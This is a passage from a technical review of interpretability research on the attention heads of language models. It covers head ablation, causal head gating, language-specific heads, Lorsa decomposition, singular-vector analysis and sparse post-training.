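Other heads seem to support a type of question rather than an ability. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing head 0.14 reduced MMLU accuracy to about the 25% expected from guessing. It had the same effect on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but did not change accuracy on ARC Challenge. Since ARC Challenge also tests knowledge, the head probably supports the format that MMLU and WMDP share rather than storing knowledge.

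Comparing this head with the maths heads gives a stronger test of selective damage. Removing one set of heads might harm maths and spare MMLU only because maths is easier to disrupt. That explanation fails if removing another set has the opposite effect. Neurologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and two of the published results for Llama 3.2 3B show it.

| Heads removed | GSM8K | MMLU |
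|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Five maths heads | 24.8 | 59.2 |
| Head 0.14 | 64.4 | 23.7 |

Not every ability depends on a few heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues could not find five heads whose removal greatly lowered WMDP scores. Scores fell by 0.5 points for biology, 3.2 for chemistry and 2.6 for cybersecurity.

The induction-head ablations in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* showed that copying repeated text is another case where five heads are too few. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a connected group of 443 of the 1,024 heads destroyed 97.1% of the benefit of seeing a text twice, while removing the same number of heads from outside the group destroyed only 2.9%. Copying in this model therefore depends on hundreds of particular heads. Exactly which heads are removed may matter less than these numbers suggest, because removing a control set matched by layer, which shared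 222 heads with the group, destroyed 90.5%.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Bair and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment, keeping the task-specific heads and removing most of the others. The model performed poorly. They conclude that the heads are necessary for the task but not sufficient, because the task also requires other parts of the network.

If the two main maths heads each bring one number to where the model needs it, 16.21 the first and 15.13 the second, losing either head leaves the model without an input to the calculation. But these heads do not add the numbers, parse the word problem or write the solution. Removing nearly all the other heads would also remove the universal ones, without which the model can hardly answer at all.

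This result is compatible with causal head gating keeping more than half of all heads for maths, because a model can need several hundred heads for a task and still fail when five particular ones are removed. Gating searches for a set of heads sufficient to do the task, while compressed sensing searches for the heads whose removal does the most harm.

The experiment was preliminary, and Bair and colleagues report no scores for it. It still shows that the five heads are not a maths module that would work without the rest of the model.

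### Removing heads to improve a task

Removing a few heads can also improve an ability. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, looked for heads whose removal raises a model's score. They ablated each head separately on one set of questions and kept the ten whose removal helped most. They then tested every combination of up to three of these heads and measured the best combination on new questions.

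Accuracy rose for all three models on all four tasks. The two largest gains were on arithmetic, where SmolLM3 rose from 70.4% to 83.5% and Llama 3.2 3B from 68.0% to 74.3%. Most of the other gains were between 1 and 3 points and may partly reflect chance. Qwen 2.5 3B's gain on arithmetic, for example, was 14 questions out of 1,000. Because the gains were measured on new questions, they are better evidence that interfering heads exist than the ablation check for causal head gating, which used the same measure as the fit.

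It may seem odd that training would leave a harmful head in place. Nguyen and colleagues offer an explanation based on a small attention model with three heads that learns two equally common tasks. Both tasks include an input U, which is 1 or −1 at random. Task A should ignore U, and task B should multiply it by a number a. If the model cannot treat U differently in the two tasks, the weight w that minimises the total squared error is a compromise:

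w² + (a − w)² is smallest at w = a/2

With a = 2, the weight is 1 and each task has an error of 1. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training can place the conflicting feature in a particular head. If that head does nothing else, removing it lowers the error on task A to 0 but raises the error on task B to 4, so the head is useful overall even though it hurts performance on task A.

This is only a possible explanation for the gains in real models, as they acknowledge. The toy model also predicts by adding up its heads' outputs, so it leaves out the interactions that could make a head harmful in one combination and helpful in another.

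### Keeping a task in one format and losing it in another

Compressed sensing looks for damage to one task, and the experimenter checks afterwards whether other tasks survive. Nam and colleagues built both aims into a single search, which they call contrastive causal head gating. The loss is

L(contrastive) = L(data to retain) − L(data to forget)

where L is the loss from the basic method. Minimising the difference makes correct answers more likely on the first dataset and less likely on the second. Nam and colleagues specify a push that closes unneeded gates, but in the published formula this term is the same in both parts and cancels out. The code may apply it only once.

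The experiment used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the six word tasks from the comparison with causal mediation. A model can learn each task from ten worked examples or from an instruction such as "Given an input word, generate the word with opposite meaning". Nam and colleagues fitted one mask on five tasks to preserve the model's performance with instructions and remove its performance with examples, then tested the mask on the sixth. They repeated this with each task held out, and again with the two formats swapped.

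Testing on a held-out task helps rule out masks that work only by suppressing particular answers. If a mask trained without the plural task still disables that task in one format, it must affect something the tasks have in common.

On the held-out tasks, accuracy in the forgotten format fell to zero or nearly zero. The table shows whether the format the mask was meant to keep remained robust.

| Held-out task | Instructions kept | Examples kept |
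|---|---|---|
| Antonym | no | no |
| Capitalise | no | yes |
| Country to capital | yes | no |
| English to French | yes | yes |
| Present to past | yes | yes |
| Singular to plural | no | yes |

The separation worked in seven of the twelve tests, but in both directions for only two tasks. For the plural task, it worked in one direction. The mask meant to preserve performance with examples reduced accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%. The mask meant to preserve performance with instructions reduced accuracy with examples from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%. Nam and colleagues describe the fall to 21% as more modest, but the model lost more than three quarters of the accuracy the mask was meant to preserve.

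They suggest that the heads that carry out a task may overlap with those that work out what the task is. A mask that removes the heads that identify the task would then also remove some of those that carry it out. This overlap would be consistent with the partial failures, but it would weaken the claim that following instructions and learning from examples have separate mechanisms.

For the tasks where both directions worked, the result is a double dissociation, so it can't be explained by one format being more fragile than the other. It is less clear what the masks separated, because the formats also differ in length and layout, and the instruction prompts contained one worked example. The forget term also keeps rewarding lower probabilities for the correct answer, so the gates may have pushed the model towards wrong answers without removing its ability to infer the task. Testing the masks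 on instructions and examples with new layouts would help distinguish these explanations.

### Heads for reasoning functions

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that perform any of eight functions in reasoning, including retrieving information from the prompt, recalling knowledge, calculating and making decisions. They used GPT-4o to divide 570 questions into 3,402 sub-questions, each labelled with one function, and human annotators checked the results. They then trained a classifier to predict each sub-question's label from the outputs of a model's heads, and ranked the heads by their contribution to the prediction.

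A head's output can reveal the type of question without affecting the answer, so Ma and colleagues also scaled the selected heads to nearly zero. They counted an answer as correct if its wording or meaning stayed close enough to the intact model's answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, 8% of retrieval answers counted as correct, compared with 85% when they suppressed the same number of random heads. The difference was much smaller for calculation, with 66% correct compared with 83%.

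In some cases, removing the selected heads did no more damage than removing random ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, 80% of calculation answers stayed correct with the calculation heads removed, compared with 70% with random heads removed. The selected heads also mattered no more than random ones for logic in Qwen3-8B, or for recall and calculation in Yi-1.5-6B.

To test selectivity, Ma and colleagues suppressed the retrieval heads on recall questions and the recall heads on retrieval questions.

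| Model | Heads suppressed | Retrieval answers preserved | Recall answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Retrieval | 8.2% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Recall | 75.3% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.2% | 30.3% |

In Qwen3-8B, each set of heads mainly affected its own function. In Llama 3.1 8B, only the recall heads were selective. Suppressing the retrieval heads damaged recall slightly more than suppressing the recall heads did on this measure, but the order was reversed on COMET, a second measure of answer quality. Ma and colleagues report this comparison for only two of the eight functions.

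The functions are also hard to separate because they depend on one another. When Ma and colleagues suppressed the retrieval heads throughout a chain of sub-questions in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the later calculation, inference, logic and decision steps fell to zero. Those steps used earlier answers, so the calculation heads could have been working correctly on the wrong numbers.

### Heads for languages

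Languages offer a cleaner comparison because the task can stay the same while the language changes. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, scored every head in three multilingual models on Wikipedia text in up to ten languages per model. They multiply each head's output by a number m, which is 1 in the intact model, and calculate how much a slight increase in m would lower the prediction loss. The larger the drop, the higher the head's score for that language. One forward and backward pass gives the scores for all heads.

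Liu and colleagues removed the top 2% of heads for each language, except those that were important in every language. In Aya-23-8B, this raised perplexity on Chinese text from 8.66 to 14.1, while removing random heads raised it only to 8.94. Perplexity on English text rose less, from 8.18 to 9.57. For almost every language, removing its own heads did the most harm, though the model usually got worse at the language without losing it entirely.

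As with maths and code, some heads mattered in all languages. Removing about 1% of the heads in Aya-23-8B lowered its average summary quality from 78.5 to 66.2 across seven languages, while removing the same number at random lowered it only to 77.7.

The language heads can also influence which language a model writes in. Mistral-7B often summarised non-English text in English, and only 35% of its summaries of Vietnamese articles were in Vietnamese. After Liu and colleagues switched off 5% of the heads, chosen for their importance to English, all of the summaries were in Vietnamese. Their quality also improved, which makes general damage a less likely explanation.

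*Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (Naufil, 2026) removed one head at a time from the last layers of Aya-23-8B and scored the model on 500 matching questions in English and Hindi. It classified a head as English-specific if removing it changed only the English score, and used the same rule for Hindi. Removing a head left both scores unchanged for only 12 of the roughly 384 heads. But the classification has no minimum effect size and no estimate of chance variation, so a head could be labelled language-specific because removing it changed a few answers.

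### Two claims about modularity

Bair and colleagues call their results evidence of a "modular organization" because removing a few heads selectively damages one ability. Nam and colleagues report "low modularity", by which they mean that heads do not have fixed roles.

A head can matter for only one ability and still have an effect that depends on which other heads are on. Suppose a model needs heads A and B together for maths and neither for reading. Removing A then damages only maths, but has no effect if B is already off. Bair and colleagues would detect A because their experiments leave nearly all the other heads on, whereas gating turns off a large share of them and can therefore reveal that A's role changes.

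Selective damage also does not show that a head serves only one task. A head could contribute to both maths and reading but have a backup only for reading. Removing it would then harm only maths. The small losses on the general benchmarks could therefore reflect redundancy in those tasks as well as separate functions.

The claims would conflict if both applied to every head and every task. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sufficient sets of heads with little overlap. If one of those sets could do maths without the five maths heads, and the intact model could use it, removing the five should barely affect maths performance. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing them cut the GSM8K score by about half. Either the other sets that can do maths also need some of these heads, or the model cannot switch to another set without further changes to its gates.

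The gating results are compatible with the first explanation, because about a quarter of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B facilitated maths in all ten fits, and the five heads could be among them. However, Nam and colleagues used the base version of the model and a different maths dataset, so settling the matter would require a new experiment.

Neither study tested whether the model could still solve maths problems with the five maths heads kept off and the gates on all the other heads refitted. If it did as well as a model with the five heads available, those heads would be necessary only in the intact model, which does not switch to an alternative circuit without refitting. If no refit restored performance, the claim that there are several independent circuits would probably be wrong for maths, though it might still hold for other tasks.

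## Whether a whole attention head is the right unit

The experiments described so far switch whole heads on and off, so they can only show what a head does as a whole. If a head does two unrelated jobs, its measured effect mixes both, and when several heads share one job, no single head has a complete role to find.

Researchers call a head *polysemantic* if it does several unrelated jobs. *Attention superposition* is the hypothesis that an attention layer does more jobs than it has heads, with each job shared among several heads and each head taking part in several jobs. Polysemantic heads and attention superposition could both make heads look more dependent on context than the underlying jobs are.

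### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose head A does two jobs on the same task. The first adds 1 to the score, and either head A or head B alone is enough to do it. The second lowers the score by 0.5, regardless of head B.

| Head B | A's useful job | A's harmful job | Effect of switching A on |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| on | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Causal head gating would label A facilitating in a fit that closes B and interfering in a fit that keeps B open. Many heads did switch between these labels across fits, and redundancy can explain this only if the heads are polysemantic. If each of A's jobs had its own switch, the harmful job's label would stay the same and only the useful job's label would depend on B.

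A's two jobs produce this change only because B can also do the useful one. If B could not, A's effect would be +0.5 whether B was on or off. Polysemanticity alone makes a head's effect vary between prompts that require different jobs, so a test for interaction has to keep the prompts the same.

Attention superposition can look like an interaction between heads. Suppose that head A writes x + y to the residual stream and head B writes x − y, where each unit of x adds 1 to the task score and each unit of leftover y, positive or negative, subtracts 1. With both heads on, the y terms cancel and the score is 2. With only one on, y remains and the score is 0. Whole-head ablation would classify this as AND, although the layer performs one useful function, which the two heads share.

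Two observations would distinguish this from an interaction between heads that each do one job. First, across a wide range of text, an S-inhibition head and a name mover each have a recognisable job, while A and B above would each look like an unexplained mixture. Second, the apparent AND disappears if the experimenter instead divides the layer into one unit that writes x and another that writes y. No such division would remove the dependence of the name movers on the S-inhibition heads, because one job uses the other's result.

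### Inspecting heads on ordinary text

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that Anthropic built for inspecting heads across a broad range of text and used on its own model, Claude Haiku 3.5. For a chosen head, the tool shows passages where the head attends strongly to some token, and highlights where the attention comes from and goes to. It also plots the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most. If the points form separate clusters, the head may be doing separate jobs.

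Another approach explains individual attention scores by splitting each one into contributions from pairs of features. Features are directions in the residual stream that represent recognisable properties of the text. In each pair, one feature is active at the token the head attends from, and the other at the token it attends to.

One of the heads came from earlier research on how the model determines where to break lines. In that task, the head attends from one newline to the previous one and helps compute the width of the line. Luger and colleagues found two more behaviours on ordinary text. The model's tokenizer splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It does the same with long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots and accounted for most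 of the examples.

Even this description was incomplete. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attention patterns and feature pairs had not shown this limit.

The head is probably polysemantic, but this does not mean that its three behaviours are in superposition. An MLP neuron writes along a single direction, so if it responds to unrelated things, later components need other neurons to distinguish those things. A head writes to many dimensions, so it can write the output of each behaviour in a separate direction. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the three behaviours also involve other heads. They suggest building three new heads, one for each behaviour, and checking that the new heads together reproduce the original head's output.

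Another head turned out to have a broader function than earlier work had suggested. That work had found that the head selects the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head was also active in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it.

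The features differed between settings and were nearly orthogonal to one another in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is therefore that the head does one general job. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

Their last case shows how one head's behaviour can depend on another's. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. The pattern was much harder to see on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, for example, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a".

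The head attended to "a" because an earlier head had written features related to Zambia at that position. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, while replacing it with the 51 other African countries gave a median of 0.27. The odd attention to "a" therefore looks like the head's usual response to a mismatched place, applied to information from the earlier head. Switching off the earlier head would test this directly.

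### Heads that serve several steps of reasoning

Narrow tasks can also make one job look like several. *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studies logic problems in which letters stand for statements. The model receives facts, rules and worked examples, and writes out a chain of deductions. At each step it must choose a known statement, decide whether to add another, and choose a rule that applies to what it has chosen.

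For each decision, they made pairs of prompts that differed in a fact or rule relevant to the choice. They then denoised each head by patching and measured how much this restored the probability of the right choice. Patching at the altered fact or rule identified heads that read information, and patching at the token just before the choice identified heads that contribute to the choice.

The same heads often ranked among the top five for several roles. Heads 10.1, 10.2 and 11.12 each took part in reading facts, rules and rule conditions, and head 17.24 took part in several decisions. In Llama 3.1 8B, heads were mainly shared between kinds of reading, while in the Qwen3 models they were shared between decisions.

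Nguyen and colleagues call these heads polysemantic, but the three kinds of reading may be too similar to support that. The tests for reading rules and reading rule conditions both replace letters in a rule's condition, and the test for reading facts changes a letter in a fact. A head that carries letters forward from the problem description, whatever role they play there, could score highly on all three. It would then have one function that covers several of the experimenter's categories, like the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5.

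Removing the heads for all three decisions, about 3% of the total, reduced the accuracy of reasoning steps to nearly zero. It also hurt performance on MMLU more than removing the same number of random heads. Some of these heads are therefore useful outside formal logic, but finding out whether they have the same function there would require inspecting them on a much wider range of text.

### Replacing a layer with thousands of smaller units

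If heads are polysemantic or in superposition, one remedy is to replace them with smaller units. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which learns a substitute for a whole attention layer. The substitute consists of many units that can each write along only one direction.

A Lorsa unit still attends from one position to earlier ones. But where an ordinary head reads a vector of 64 or 128 numbers from each position, the unit reads a single number, by taking the dot product of the residual-stream vector xⱼ with a learned vector w. Its activation at position i is the weighted sum of these numbers:

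zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ × (w · xⱼ)

The unit then multiplies zᵢ by its output direction and adds the result to the residual stream. At each position, only the units with the largest activations write anything, which makes the substitute sparse. Because zᵢ is a sum over earlier positions, a researcher can see exactly how much each earlier token contributed to it.

The table gives the sizes for one layer.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
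|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units that write at each position | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of queries and keys | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters in the original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters in the Lorsa layer | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa's units are not fully independent, because groups of 64 or 128 share the same queries and keys. He et al. wanted to simplify the queries and keys too, but performance dropped sharply when these had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, so they kept the full size and saved parameters by sharing. Lorsa therefore divides a head's output much more finely than its attention pattern, and each group resembles an ordinary head whose output dimensions can turn on and off separately.

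The substitute is trained to produce the same output as the original layer from the same residual-stream input, with the squared difference between the two outputs as the loss. He and colleagues trained a substitute for every layer of both models, using 800 million tokens of text for each model. The loss does not reward units that people can understand, but a layer that must produce each output with few units is expected to learn meaningful ones. This happens with sparse autoencoders, which decompose a model's activations into features in a similar way.

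### What Lorsa recovers

In Pythia-160M, Lorsa found finer versions of several known kinds of head, including induction heads, name movers and copy-suppression heads. One unit performs induction only for the word "you", and another mainly for last names. Lorsa also found successor heads, which continue sequences such as numbers, and units that attend to the first token.

He and colleagues also had GPT-4o write an explanation of each unit and then use it to predict the unit's activity. In 24 comparisons across the model's layers, Lorsa units scored better than features from sparse autoencoders in 6 and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. By this test, the units are about as easy to explain as autoencoder features, but the comparisons did not include the original heads.

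Dividing a model into units smaller than whole attention heads can be informative, as with the arithmetic units in Llama 3.1 8B. For the prompt "36+62=", three units carry information about each number to the end of the prompt.

| Number | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Only match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | from 27 to 43 | ends in 4, 5 or 6 | ends in 6, 7 or 8 | 36 |
| Second | from 55 to 99 | from 38 to 63 | ends in 2 | 62 |

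The units for the first number are all in layer 16, and those for the second are all in layer 15. The two maths heads from the previous section, in the instruction-tuned version of this model, are in the same layers (16.21 for the first number and 15.13 for the second). Each head may therefore contain several of the units, but matching layers alone do not prove this.

The example also suggests that smaller units can still interact. Without the unit for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, the remaining clues about the first number fit 34, 35 and 36. If later components combine the clues, how useful each one is depends on the others. The units would have clearer descriptions than a whole head, but they still wouldn't have fixed roles.

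### The error that remains

Lorsa only approximates the original layer. In tests of different ways to initialize training, it left 11.2% to 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. The worst result came from fixing the queries and keys at their original values, so Lorsa does more than divide up the outputs of existing attention patterns.

An 11% error in a layer's output could reduce performance on a given task by more or less than 11%, because the missing part could be noise or could contain a rare signal that the task depends on. The error also tended to resemble that of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer. He and colleagues suggest that both methods may fail on the same structures, such as very rare features or features that do not correspond to single directions.

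Most of the units never become active, which wastes much of the larger layer. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes a way to initialize each unit within the part of the output space that one original head uses. This kind of initialization could also affect the results, since units that start inside one head may be more likely to stay there.

Lorsa treats each layer separately, so it cannot find a job that heads in several layers share. Early attempts to find units that affect the queries or keys of later units also failed, although such interactions are central to the indirect-object circuit. Luger and colleagues also object that some jobs may need many output directions. Copying any word from earlier in the text is one job, but Lorsa must split it into separate units for different words.

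### Whether heads really share jobs

He and colleagues also measured how much each original head in Pythia-160M contributed to each Lorsa unit, and counted the fewest heads that together supplied more than 90% of a unit's output. About half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. The paper's main text gives a lower figure for units that draw on multiple heads, about 25%.

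This count can overstate sharing. If one head supplied 89% of a unit and another supplied the rest, the unit would count as coming from two heads. A unit would also count this way if two heads did the same job independently. For example, the unit for "you" draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, which are both recognisable induction heads. They may be partly redundant, or their contributions may add up, and only ablating them separately and together would show which.

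Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a behaviour that is hard to understand from any single head but clear when several are viewed together. In May 2026 they suspected that such cases exist but knew of no confirmed example in a real large language model. Toy models do show attention superposition. He and colleagues cite one constructed so that two heads do five separate jobs.

The newer *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) divides a model's weights into components instead of dividing its outputs. The three behaviours it examines include attending to the previous token and moving information from the previous syntactic boundary. Its components in attention layers usually span more than one head, which strengthens the case that heads share jobs. However, a method that can merge heads may also group heads that do the same thing. The stricter standard requires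 the individual heads to be unintelligible on their own.

### Splitting a head by its singular vectors

A less costly approach looks for separate jobs within one head's existing weights. A head's query and key matrices combine into a single matrix that determines its attention scores. Singular value decomposition rewrites this matrix as a sum of simple parts:

score = Σₖ σₖ × (r · uₖ) × (vₖ · s)

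Here r and s are the residual-stream vectors at the attending and attended positions. Each part k multiplies the dot product of r and uₖ by the dot product of s and vₖ, and scales the result by the singular value σₖ. If the directions uₖ and vₖ match features, the parts show which features determine where the head attends, without extra training.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested this in a toy model with known features. When they trained a head to respond to particular pairs of features, its singular vectors came to match those pairs. They also proved that an exact match should occur for one pair if the features are spread evenly in all directions.

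The true features in real models are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested whether a few terms of the sum account for most of a head's attention to a token, as they should if the head attends because of a few features. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough for the indirect-object heads. When they randomly rotated the directions, the scores were no longer concentrated in a few terms, so a few large singular values alone do not explain the result.

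The count of one to four parts can understate how many parts have large effects, because some parts lower the score. If four parts contribute 5, 4, −3 and −2, the total is 4, and the first part alone is enough to reach it even though all four are large. The result also covers only one task at a time, and a head could use two parts for indirect objects and quite different ones for computer code. That would make the method useful for separating a polysemantic head's functions, but it would not find a function shared among heads, since it analyzes each head separately.

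### Training a model to use fewer connections

Researchers can change a model so that it uses simpler mechanisms, instead of searching for simpler units in a finished model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* by continuing to train existing models. In an ordinary head, every token attends at least slightly to every earlier token. The researchers gave each of these token-to-token links, or attention edges, a gate that is either 0 (closed) or 1 (open). Training minimised the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss at a set level.

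GPT-2 small kept only 0.22% of its attention edges and OLMo-7B only 0.44%, but both lost little accuracy at predicting text. GPT-2's loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 and OLMo's from 2.25 to about 2.29, which raised perplexity by about 2% and 4% respectively. OLMo also largely kept its scores on several benchmarks.

To compare circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked the heads by activation patching and kept the smallest number that preserved 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. For copying a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Across the tasks, the sparse models needed between 1.4 and 4.5 times fewer heads, and between 5.4 and 97 times fewer attention edges. The drop in edges is partly a result of training, which had already removed more than 99% of them. The drop in heads is more informative because the penalty did not count heads.

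*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, applies the same idea to all of a model's weights. They trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each component connects to only a few others. The smallest circuits, averaged over several simple tasks, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on the training text. Ablating a circuit and nothing else severely damaged performance, so these circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

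A match in loss does not show how much sparsity harms performance, because an ordinary model of the same size might have had a lower loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports only that weight-sparse models retain "some language modeling capability". It also reports that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights of ordinary models. Performance seems to suffer more than with sparse attention, where training starts from a capable model and can keep the loss close to its original value.

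### What an altered model says about the original

The 9-head circuit in the sparse GPT-2 shows that a model of this kind can copy text with few heads, but not that the original needed only 9 heads and had 52 spare ones. Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the computation in attention is redundant. However, they updated all of GPT-2's weights during 1.2 million training steps, which could have moved a job that many heads once shared into a few.

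Their own comparison suggests that the mechanism changed. On the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 overlapped by about 40% to 50%. How this compares with chance depends on the length of the lists. Two random lists of 10 heads out of 144 would share 7% of their members on average, but two random lists of 61 would share 42%. For individual attention edges, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads.

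Draye and colleagues do not regard this as a failure, since they aim to reorganise the model rather than preserve its circuits. If people use the sparse model itself, its own circuits are the ones that matter. The problem arises when researchers use the sparse model to explain the original.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and ordinary models more closely by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one. Linear maps called bridges convert the residual stream of one model into that of the other. Training required the combined model to predict text well when some layers came from the sparse model and others from the ordinary one. Good performance would show that corresponding layers carry interchangeable information, but the layers could still compute it in different ways.

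A stronger test would use the sparse model to make predictions about the original. Suppose the sparse model has two heads that interact and a third that acts independently. A researcher could identify the corresponding heads or directions in the original and ablate them separately and together. If the original showed the same pattern on new prompts, the sparse model's circuit would be a good guide to the original. Otherwise, the circuit would explain only the sparse model.
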